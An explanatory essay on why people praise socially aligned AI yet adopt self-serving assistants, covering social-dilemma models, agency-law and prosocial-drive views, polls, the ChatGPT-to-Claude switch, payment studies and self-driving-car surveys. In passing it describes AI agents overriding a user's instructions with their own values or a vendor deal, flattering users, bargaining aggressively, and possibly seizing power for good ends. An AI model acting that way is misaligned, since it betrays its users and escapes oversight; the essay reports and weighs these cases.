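# The gap between wanting aligned AI and adopting it

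## What is the gap, and when is it a collective-action problem?

People often say that artificial intelligence should benefit everyone, but then choose, or say they would choose, systems that put their own interests first. Researchers call an AI system "aligned" when it pursues the goals people want it to. The gap between wanting aligned AI and adopting it depends on whose goals those are and who is worse off when they conflict.

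Suppose someone wants an *AI delegate* (a system that acts for its user towards other people or their systems) to reserve tables, and finds two on sale at the same price. Assistant A books four restaurants for the same evening, lets its user pick one at the last minute and abandons the other three bookings. Assistant B books one table and cancels it promptly if plans change. A is the better product for the buyer, but it harms the restaurants that hold tables for nobody and the diners who find those restaurants full. Something close to A already exists. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes bots that book tables and resell the reservations for a fee. This raises the price for customers the restaurant may want to keep, and also hurts the restaurant if nobody turns up.

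Assistant A is *user-aligned AI*, a system that does what its own user or operator wants. Assistant B is *socially aligned AI*, which also gives weight to its effects on other people. A is also a *self-serving system* because it benefits its adopter while harming others. Many user-aligned systems are not self-serving. For example, a spell-checker that does exactly what the writer wants harms nobody. The empty tables are an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice.

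Suppose the buyer tells a pollster that booking assistants ought to treat restaurants fairly. That is a *stated preference*, something a person says they value or would choose. If the same buyer then pays for A, the payment is a *revealed preference*, an actual choice, at a real cost, from which an observer can infer what the buyer values. A *purchase intention*, such as "I would probably buy B", is also a stated preference. Much of the research on the gap compares only stated answers, one about what would be good for society and one about what the respondent would get for themselves. The surveys on self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers have this form. Such a comparison can show that people answer the two questions differently, but not what they do when money changes hands. The difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they do when it costs them is called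 *hypothetical bias*.

Choices are imperfect evidence too. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that, in simple economic theory, an observer can work out people's goals from their actions and their actions from their goals. Real people pursue several conflicting values, and their behaviour may not fit any consistent ranking of outcomes. The buyer of Assistant A may also not know about the other three tables.

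### Aligned with the user, or with everyone

Korinek and Balwit wrote their conceptual paper because people use the phrase "our goals" too loosely. They distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whether or not it imposes externalities on others, from *social alignment*, in which it considers the welfare of everybody it affects. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system. When the operator is the user, a directly aligned assistant is user-aligned.

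To achieve direct alignment, the operator has to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. In one of their examples, Ted wants an unbiased program to screen job applications, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, so Ted fails at direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation, and changes nothing. His system does what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a variant where Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, the same system is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

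If engineers perfected all three steps, the dismayed Mark would get a system that no longer polarises, but the indifferent Mark would get what he has now, because nothing in the steps gives him a reason to care what happens to other people. Solving user alignment therefore does not solve social alignment, which Korinek and Balwit expect to need outside pressure (norms, laws, taxes) unless the operator is a perfect altruist.

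Social alignment is also harder to define. A socially aligned system can still have some negative externalities. On Korinek and Balwit's account, a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be well worth having, and a firm whose AI takes customers from a rival harms the rival in a way that most societies permit. Because people disagree on some questions, Korinek and Balwit ask only that a system respect the rankings on which a society broadly agrees, such as those that favor saving lives. They accept that contested questions may have no socially aligned answer. A survey question about AI that "serves everyone" can easily obscure these tradeoffs and disagreements.

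### One hundred users

An example with invented numbers shows how a group of people can all want socially aligned assistants and all decline to use one. Each of 100 users can adopt such an assistant or stay with a self-serving one. A user who adopts one loses 4, through missed restaurant tables or worse deals, but creates a benefit of 10. That benefit is spread evenly over all 100 people, so each of them, including the adopter, receives 0.10.

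| Other users who adopt | Result of declining | Result of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.90 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 9.90 | 6.00 |

In every row, declining beats adopting by 3.90. A user who thinks only of their own result will therefore decline, no matter what they expect the others to do. All 100 users reason this way and end with nothing, although each would have had 6 if all had adopted.

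This is a *social dilemma*, also commonly called a collective-action problem, in which each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. The benefit in the example is a *public good*, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. *Free riding* is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The lone decliner among 99 adopters free rides, collecting 9.90 and doing better than anyone else in the group.

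Write *c* for the cost to an adopter, *B* for the total benefit each adoption creates and *N* for the number of people who share it. Adopting pays privately when *B/N* is greater than *c*. Universal adoption pays for the group when *B* is greater than *c*. The dilemma exists only in between, when

*B/N* < *c* < *B*.

The collective-action problem disappears with two users instead of 100, because each adopter gives up 4 and gets back 5, so they need no persuading. It also disappears if restraint means giving up 12, because universal adoption would then leave everyone 2 worse off and people would be right to decline. Concern for others can remove the problem too. A lone adopter loses a net 3.90 and gives the other 99 people 9.90 in total, so anyone who values a stranger's gain at about 39 per cent or more of their own would adopt even if no one else did.

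A self-interested user would truthfully say that it would be better if everyone had the socially aligned assistant, but that they won't get one themselves. This is neither hypocritical nor confused, because a user's own choice is a separate question from what would be best for everyone to have. We should expect an honest person in a social dilemma to give both answers.

The restaurant example makes a generous assumption, which is that the people who give something up are also the people who benefit. If the whole benefit of 10 goes to restaurant owners who never use a booking assistant, universal adoption leaves every user 4 worse off. Society as a whole may still come out ahead, but the users have no shared interest in universal adoption. Their interests conflict with the owners', and a rule that binds everyone would hurt the users to benefit the owners.

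Benefits may not add up neatly either. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not carry over from single systems to groups of them. He draws on an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organisations made up of several such agents met business goals more effectively than single agents, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies give reason to doubt that a hundred well-behaved assistants produce a hundred times the benefit of one, but they do not measure the shortfall.

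### What assistants might do to the dilemma

People faced such dilemmas long before AI and often manage them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study largely from Google DeepMind and Google Research, examines what happens when assistants handle these dilemmas for their users.

Cases that a law already settles are easier. Everyone has to pay for goods in a shop, for example, and a developer can build that rule into an assistant as a fixed constraint, as long as a regulator or the industry backs it with penalties that stop providers from winning customers by breaking it for them. Many dilemmas are hard to handle this way, such as how far each country should cut its use of polluting energy, or whether someone should buy a ticket for neighbourhood fireworks they can see from the street. The answers depend on what other people are doing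 and what the community expects, and Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could list in advance the constraints needed to cover them.

For an assistant that serves only its user, they argue, defecting (taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others) may then look rational. Social norms and concern for reputation help restrain people in the same position. Someone who watches from the street without paying, for example, might meet a neighbour who paid. A user-aligned assistant gives many people a powerful way to act on self-interest without necessarily facing those checks, so it could make existing dilemmas worse.

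Bargaining between assistants adds a further pressure. Suppose Rita wants sushi, Robert wants pizza, and their assistants have to agree on a restaurant. The assistant that commits first and most firmly gets its user's choice and leaves the other user with fewer options. Gabriel and colleagues compare this to the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car forces the other to swerve. The assistants that their own users judge most successful would therefore be the pushiest ones.

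These are arguments rather than evidence about what people buy, and the real cases that Gabriel and colleagues cite are weaker than their reasoning. They point to online content that drives polarisation when the goal is user engagement, and to software that buys up tickets for resale. But a platform usually sets the engagement goal, not the user, and they say the ticket profits go to the software's developers at the consumer's expense. Neither case shows ordinary users choosing a self-serving assistant over a considerate one. Gabriel and colleagues also suggest that networked assistants could pool what users volunteer to share, route cars to reduce congestion, or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful. The assistants might also help to gather the critical mass of cooperators that many shared projects need to start.

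### Should an assistant be loyal?

People disagree about whether an assistant ought to give weight to anyone besides its user. Riedl and Desai approach the question through the law of agency, which covers cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. An agent owes the principal loyalty, so someone sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not pocket the difference. Riedl and Desai then imagine an AI agent told to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two identical ones and chooses the more expensive one because that seller has pledged to end animal cruelty and the agent's training favours such commitments. The purchase is within budget, but the user has unknowingly paid extra to support someone else's values. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where an action would break the law.

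On this view, third parties are protected in a different way: they get information they can use to look after their own interests. An agent should disclose whom it acts for, so a restaurant could turn away a reseller's bot and accept a regular customer's assistant. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) likewise treats assistants as fiduciaries, people with a duty to act in someone else's interest, and adds that loyalty is not the same as obedience. A good assistant would gently challenge its user's impulses, and few people would expect even a loyal lawyer to explain how to commit a crime.

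*AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes the opposite case. A lorry driver who sees a crash pulls over to help, though it delays the delivery, and most people admire this. Forethought wants AI systems to have comparable "proactive prosocial drives", which favour actions that help the wider world even when they make the AI slightly less helpful to the user. As AI systems take on more autonomous work in companies and governments, the cumulative effect of these drives could be enormous.

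One objection is that this lets AI companies impose their own values. Forethought replies that companies should keep the drives uncontroversial (nothing on abortion, for instance) and publish them. It also offers a justification that fits the 100 users. If one could ask all users how they wanted AI models to behave in every situation, and not only when they themselves were using them, they might well want the models to favour actions that leave everyone better off. A second worry is that a system that aims at good outcomes for society might seize power to bring them about. Forethought therefore recommends narrow habits over broad goals, and would rank these habits below staying under human control and not deceiving anyone. It admits that these limits would give up some of the benefit.

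Company policies differ. On Forethought's reading, Claude's constitution permits a limited amount of this behaviour, while OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from adopting the benefit of society as an independent goal. Forethought adds that it is unclear how either document relates to what the models actually do.

Gabriel and colleagues take a position between the two. They say the idea of an assistant allows some partiality towards the user. In their view, a system is misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours the user at society's expense, or if it unduly limits the user's freedom for a collective goal. They use rights, and principles that come out of fair public deliberation, to decide what is disproportionate.

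Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Riedl and Desai worry chiefly about companies that tilt an assistant against its own user, and nothing in Forethought's case requires that. The real disagreement concerns lawful acts that help the user but burden other people. In Großmann's example, anyone may submit comments to a public body, and AI makes it so easy to submit hundreds that the institution can no longer cope. An assistant that is loyal within the law would keep submitting them until the law changed. The loyalty view therefore relies entirely on legislation to prevent such harms, and if Gabriel and colleagues are right about the fireworks, legislation cannot prevent all of them. The weakness of Forethought's view is that a developer that builds in restraint still has to find customers for it, and Forethought itself mentions the competitive pressure to make AI simply follow instructions.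 Buyers may not mind a very small cost, but they would notice a cost of 4, and which kind of assistant would then spread is a question for formal models of adoption.

### Four reasons for a gap

Free riding is only one reason people might praise socially aligned AI but use something else. It requires them to understand the choice, want the shared benefit, and prefer that others bear the burden of providing it.

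Ignorance can cause the gap without any such calculation. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds one item at $425 and another at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user asked for a price under $500, got one, and never learns of the cheaper offer. If people cannot see when an assistant acts against their own interests, they are unlikely to see what it does to strangers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a similar point about long conversations. Each reply can look helpful on its own, but users have no reliable way to tell whether the answers serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged. This work is also an argument rather than a measurement.

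Temptation is different again, because the user may know well what the system does. *Sycophancy*, for example, is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. It is pleasant, but it can leave the user with a bad judgement that someone should have questioned, and the user bears the harm later. The conflict is between what a person wants now and what they would want on reflection, and it can arise without anyone free riding on others.

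The remaining possibility is that the praise never expressed a preference. It is easy to say that AI should serve humanity, and a respondent may just be agreeing with the wording or giving an answer that makes them look good. In that case, only their choice of what to adopt shows what they prefer, and it involves no failure that needs explaining.

Only free riding is a social dilemma. The four explanations also predict different reactions when something about the choice changes:

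| Explanation | Clear facts about the system | A chance to bind only oneself | A costly rule that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Same choice | Declines | Accepts, if the shared gain exceeds the cost |
| Ignorance | Choice changes | Has no need of it once informed | Accepts once informed |
| Temptation | Little change | Accepts | Accepts |
| No real preference | Little change | Declines | Declines |

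These tendencies have exceptions. Someone who does not foresee their own weakness will turn down a chance to bind themselves, and will look like a free rider. *Conditional cooperators*, people who cooperate if they expect enough others to do so, may not need a binding rule if they have good reason to believe others will join in. In an *ethical opt-out*, a person refuses to use a machine because they dislike the moral rules it follows. This refusal looks the same as selfishness in sales figures, but the person may object to anyone's machine following those rules and would vote against making them compulsory. A single purchase can also have several causes. For example, an assistant that tells its user they were right in a quarrel with a neighbour flatters the user, may mislead them, and leaves the neighbour worse off.

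## What do people say they want from AI, and do their choices match?

To distinguish free riding from ignorance, temptation or an empty answer, researchers need to know what people say about AI and what the same people then do. There is far more evidence about what they say. In the United States, large majorities tell pollsters they want safety rules and slower development, while the share of adults who use AI keeps rising. Neither finding shows how much anyone would give up for socially aligned AI.

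### Support for rules and a slower pace

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 Gallup survey that asked US adults to choose between two priorities for their government. Eighty per cent wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. In the same survey, 79 per cent also thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

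Several newer polls asked people to choose between these two wishes. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025), eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose a careful approach that manages the risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even when the question presented it as possibly giving up the American lead. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports a series of forced choices given to 1,007 likely voters in June. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. An advocacy group has an interest in the result, but Gallup's margin was about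 as wide.

Support is at least as high when the question mentions no cost. In a June survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent of US adults supported requiring AI companies to publish their safety-test results, and 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block a system that poses a risk.

Three polls taken at different times of the year found that nearly two thirds of respondents think AI is developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, put the figure at 63 per cent, while 19 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. YouGov also found 63 per cent in July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 per cent in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in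 ten of those adults said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reports that people want AI slowed but very few want it stopped, partly because most think the country has to compete.

Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly is low and probably falling. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent trusted them "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31 per cent a year before, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65 per cent said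 the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

All these answers are stated preferences, and nearly all concern what a government or a company should do. The drawbacks mentioned in the questions, such as slower development or a lead lost to China, fall on the country as a whole. Nobody had to say whether they would accept a less helpful assistant or a higher monthly bill. Someone could also favour every rule in these polls out of self-interest rather than concern for other people, since rules on data security, for example, protect the respondent's own data.

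The polls also do not show whether people want AI systems themselves to weigh other people's interests. In YouGov's July poll, 73 per cent said they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11 per cent said they did. Someone who distrusts AI on ethics might therefore want both strict laws for AI companies and an assistant that does what it is told and leaves ethical decisions to its user.

### Using what one wants regulated

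Over the same period, more people started using AI. Pew found that 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025. Gallup found that 52 per cent of employees used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

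Some people who criticise AI also use it. Pew asked the same adults about both, and 63 per cent said AI is moving too fast while 49 per cent said they use chatbots. Those figures add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent must belong to both groups. The true overlap is probably larger.

The same calculation works for two other large surveys. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 US adults recruited online without random sampling. The other is a joint study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) present in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. It sampled over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

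| Survey | Fieldwork | Stated view | Reported use | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63%: AI is advancing too quickly | 49% use chatbots | 12% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | 80%: take a careful approach | 48% use AI monthly | 28% |
| Rutgers | July 2026 | 59%: regulate AI strictly | 72% have used a major AI tool | 31% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 70%: regulation is required | 66% use AI regularly | 36% |

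In the Fox News poll, this means that more than half of the people who use AI every month also want its developers to go carefully. Polls that report users' views separately show the same pattern. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. Navigator Research found that both users and non-users preferred more regulation. Users do trust AI more than adults overall do, but fewer than half trust it to be fair. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 46 per cent of users trusted it somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31 per cent of all adults.

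People who want stricter AI rules but still use chatbots are no more hypocritical than the 100 users who declined the considerate assistant. Someone can likewise want stricter food-safety laws and still buy food sold under the current ones. A rule changes what every company sells, while one person who gives up chatbots loses their benefits without slowing AI development.

People also seem to expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. Forty per cent of Pew's respondents thought AI would be bad for society over the next 20 years, but 31 per cent thought it would be bad for them personally. Three in ten said chatbots made them more productive, and one in twenty said less productive. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in all 47 countries trusted the technical ability of AI systems more than their safety or their effect on people and society. Someone who trusts AI's ability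 more than its safety has good reason to use it and to want it regulated.

Some AI use is hardly a choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Sixty per cent of Pew's respondents read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results whether or not users want them. Use in these surveys is also self-reported and often free, so it is a weaker sign of what people value than a payment would be.

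The hardest problem is that nobody can buy alignment separately. Products differ in price, speed and ability as well as in how they treat other people. Suppose a user would pay $3 a month extra for a chatbot that is more considerate of others, but a less considerate one does work worth $5 a month more to her. She chooses the less considerate one. An observer can conclude only that she values considerate behaviour at less than $5 a month, and can't tell whether she values it at $3 or not at all. To learn more, the observer would need to see her choose between two products that are nearly the same except in how considerate they are.

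### Leaving ChatGPT for Claude

An episode in early 2026 came fairly close to this. On Friday 27 February OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Its rival Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms on ethical grounds. Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks the app market, recorded 295 per cent more US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on Saturday than on Friday. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9 per cent. Daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times the previous month's level.

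The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), using Sensor Tower's data, reported that Anthropic's Claude was the most popular iPhone app in the US from that Saturday, and the most popular app across all phones on Monday 2 March. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775 per cent on the Saturday.

These actions are stronger evidence than survey answers, but they were easy to take. Anyone can delete an app in seconds and install a capable competitor for free, and someone who deletes the app can still keep a paid subscription or use the website. Some of Claude's new users were probably just curious after seeing it in the news.

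It is also hard to tell how many people switched. A percentage rise in uninstalls cannot be turned into a number of people without the usual daily figure. Just before the episode, 44 per cent of US adults told Pew they used ChatGPT and 6 per cent said they used Claude. If 1 per cent of adults had switched from ChatGPT to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by a sixth and ChatGPT's would have shrunk by about 2 per cent. A surge that puts Claude at the top of the download charts may therefore mean only a small loss for ChatGPT.

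How long the effect lasted is unclear. The uninstall figures cover only four days, and uninstalls were still rising at the end of that period, by 8 per cent on 3 March. Download and uninstall figures also don't show how many people cancelled their subscriptions or how many were still using Claude a month or two later, which we would need to know to tell whether people stayed away.

The users objected to a contract that ChatGPT's maker had signed. The way the chatbot treated third parties while working for them had not changed, and nobody had to accept a worse table or a worse deal to leave. The episode is good evidence that some people will act on ethical grounds when doing so is easy, but it can't show how many would still do so if the more ethical product were also less useful.

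### What people would pay

Researchers can ask people how much they would pay for an AI system, but the answers are subject to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. To measure this bias, economists ask one group what they would pay for something and have a similar group buy it with real money, then divide the hypothetical amount by the real one. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means people say they would pay twice what they actually pay.

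Estimates of the typical ratio of stated to actual value vary. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their values about threefold on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found a median ratio of only 1.35. A few very high ratios pull up an average but barely affect a median. Both reviews are much older than today's AI products, so neither ratio is a reliable correction for a survey about chatbots. People may also exaggerate when a question is about ethics, because a generous answer makes them look good.

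An *incentive-compatible* method removes the reason to exaggerate by making it in people's interest to answer honestly. In one common version, the buyer writes down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below the bid, the buyer must buy at that price. Otherwise, there is no sale. The bid determines whether the buyer gets the product, but not the price.

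Suppose a considerate booking assistant is worth $6 to someone, and its price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $20. If he bids $10 to seem generous and the price comes out at $8, he has to pay $8 for something worth $6 to him. The price lands between $6 and $10 one time in five, and he then overpays by $2 on average, so exaggerating costs him an average of 40 cents. His best bid is $6, because bidding too low can also leave him worse off. If he bids $4 and the price is $5, he misses a purchase that would have left him $1 better off.

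The most detailed recent figures on paying for AI agents come from a survey in which nobody had to pay, rather than from a method like this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health, and each person saw one scenario from each area. For each task, respondents stated how much they would pay in dollars for an automated version, both as a one-time purchase and as a monthly subscription.

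The median answer was $10 for a one-time service and $5 for a month, and about three answers in ten were $0. One person offered $200,000 for a single service, which shows how unrestrained answers can be when people don't have to pay what they offer. A person who gave the median monthly answer for all nine tasks would be promising $45 a month, but the survey never asked people to add up their answers. If people overstated by the factor of 1.35, the median one-time payment would be about $7.40, and if they overstated threefold, it would be about $3.30.

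Even in a survey, people's desire for an AI agent did not match their willingness to pay for it. They wanted AI to do the largest share of the work in travel, but the median one-time offer there was only $5. The median was $15 for workplace tasks, which they were less keen to hand over. People who trusted the agent more were more likely to offer something, but among those who did, trust was not clearly related to the amount. People who expected to save money were more likely to make an offer and tended to offer more.

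None of these amounts measures what people would pay for alignment. Wheeler and colleagues asked whether an agent might put its provider's business goals ahead of the user's needs, but they did not offer a better-behaved agent at a higher price. They also asked how much each task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about, and found no independent link between that and how much of the task people wanted to automate. But that question was about friends and family, and a self-serving system mostly harms strangers. An experimenter could measure what people would pay to protect strangers by giving everyone the self-serving Assistant A and taking binding bids for an upgrade to the considerate Assistant B.

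### Telling an AI what one wants

People may describe their own preferences badly even when they have no reason to exaggerate. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used real payments to test whether an AI delegate learns more about a person from written instructions or from a few past choices.

Ellis and Huang asked 267 US adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. A lottery here is a set of possible payments with a probability for each. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose between similar lotteries for them, and finally made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 only a subject's first 13 choices and another copy only the subject's instructions, then counted how often each copy correctly predicted the new choices.

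At the end of the experiment, the experimenters drew one decision at random, either from the subject's own new choices or from those an AI agent had made for them, and played the chosen lottery for a real bonus. Because any decision could count, subjects had a financial incentive to choose honestly and write clear instructions, as in the honest bid.

The copy that had seen past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, the copy with the written instructions 71 per cent, and the model with no information about the subject 65 per cent. Two choices from the more difficult questions were enough to match the instructions. Two from easy questions, where almost everyone picks the same lottery, raised the score only to 68 per cent.

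The problem seems to lie in how people write instructions. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write them from a subject's first 13 choices, the instructions did about as well as the choices, at 73 per cent. They were more than six times as long as the ones people wrote. People had the most trouble when their choices departed from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a bigger one, but switch to the bigger prize when the chances are 25 and 20 per cent. Both chances have shrunk by the same factor, so under the standard theory the preference should stay the same. Subjects who never showed such a reversal communicated about equally well through instructions and choices.

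The three-point difference should not be given much weight, because the written instructions worked better for 28 per cent of subjects and tied for another 27 per cent. Subjects were also bad at telling which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate of the two agents when asked to choose, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

The result may not extend to moral preferences. A lottery pays only the person who chooses it, and there is little to be embarrassed about in the choice. The instructions and the choices were both meant to reveal the subject's taste for risk, and the later choices could serve as the correct answer. Ellis and Huang note that this approach fails when people want to look good or give in to immediate temptation, because it may then be unclear which preference is the true one. In a social dilemma, a person's choices also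 depend on what they expect others to do. An AI delegate trained on the 100 users' choices would learn to decline the considerate assistant, because those choices would not show that every user would have preferred that everyone accept it.

AI models differ over whether to follow a person's written instructions or their past choices when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang gave models both, and when the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With lotteries, one can check which of them was right. There is no correct answer to check against when someone writes that restaurants deserve fair treatment but has booked four tables every Friday for a year. An AI delegate that perfectly predicts the next four bookings has learned the person's habit, but they may have written the instructions to change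 that habit.

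## Why do people approve of self-sacrificing cars but not want to buy one?

The best-known experiments on the gap concern self-driving cars. Suppose a car with one passenger cannot stop in time and must either hit ten pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. A casualty-minimising (socially aligned) car swerves, while a protective (self-serving) car stays on course. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people which car was more moral and which they would rather own. *Science* published the paper in 2016, and most later work on the question responds to it.

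### The six surveys

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each of them 25 cents.

In Study 1, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median rating was 85 for how cars should be programmed and 70 for how people thought manufacturers would actually program them. They therefore expected real cars to favour the passenger somewhat more than they should.

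In Study 2, 451 people considered sacrifices that would save between one and 100 pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved when the passenger's death would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved until it reached the level of Study 1. A social dilemma would also begin only when a sacrifice saves more than one person, because exchanging one life for another gains the group nothing. If every car would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, people who both ride and walk would be less likely to die overall, but each would be safer still in a car that protected its passengers.

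Study 3 was the first to measure willingness to buy. Its 259 participants each imagined riding alone, with a coworker, or with a family member. Even with a relative in the car, their average moral rating of the sacrifice stayed above the midpoint of the scale. But their median likelihood of buying, rated from 1 to 100, was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the casualty-minimising one.

The figure of 19 is for a car that would kill the buyer and a family member, so it does not show how people value their own lives against those of strangers. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, interprets the study's chart as showing that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the casualty-minimising car. If that is right, much of the gap in Study 3 comes from the wish to protect a relative.

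Study 4 is better evidence of a social dilemma because participants also rated algorithms for other people's cars. Each of 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for purchase. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people did well on all three. People were therefore willing to buy a car that would sacrifice someone to save more people, but less willing if they would be the one sacrificed.

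In MIT News' *Driverless cars*, Rahwan summed up the result as "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs". This overstates the findings. The sacrificing algorithm kept two thirds of its points when people thought about buying it, and the protective car in Study 3 got a lukewarm 50.

The last two surveys were about the law. In Study 5, 376 people considered a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the car's occupant to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as moral, with a median of 70 out of 100, whether the driver or the algorithm made the decision. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest when an algorithm saved ten people, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average was 33 to 46.

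In Study 6, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car with and without a government rule requiring it to minimise casualties. The median rating was 21 with the rule and 59 without it. This does not mean that 21 per cent of people would buy the regulated car.

All six surveys compare only what respondents said, and the respondents were US online workers who were not necessarily representative of the country. Nobody bought a car, and no manufacturer was selling either kind. Bonnefon and colleagues say the large gap in Study 6 is a snapshot of opinion on a very new issue and might not last.

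### Refusing the car altogether

Free riding alone does not easily explain why respondents mostly rejected regulation, because free riders should accept a binding rule that leaves them better off. Respondents may have rejected regulation partly because anyone who disliked the rule could keep driving an ordinary car, so it would not have bound everyone.

In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue that people can undermine an ethical rule by opting out of the technology that follows it. Even if ethicists agreed on the best rule for self-driving cars, it would save nobody if enough customers found it repugnant and refused to buy the cars. Similarly, people who dislike how an algorithm allocates kidneys can decline to register as donors, and voters who dislike sentencing algorithms can elect judges who promise not to use them. Bonnefon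 and colleagues take no side on whether governments should adjust the rules to public opinion or try to change that opinion, but they argue that both approaches require finding out what people will accept.

Refusing to buy self-driving cars could lead to deaths, because the cars may prevent many ordinary crashes, whatever they do in the rare cases where someone has to die. The 2015 paper therefore warns that a rule meant to save lives could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the switch to safer cars.

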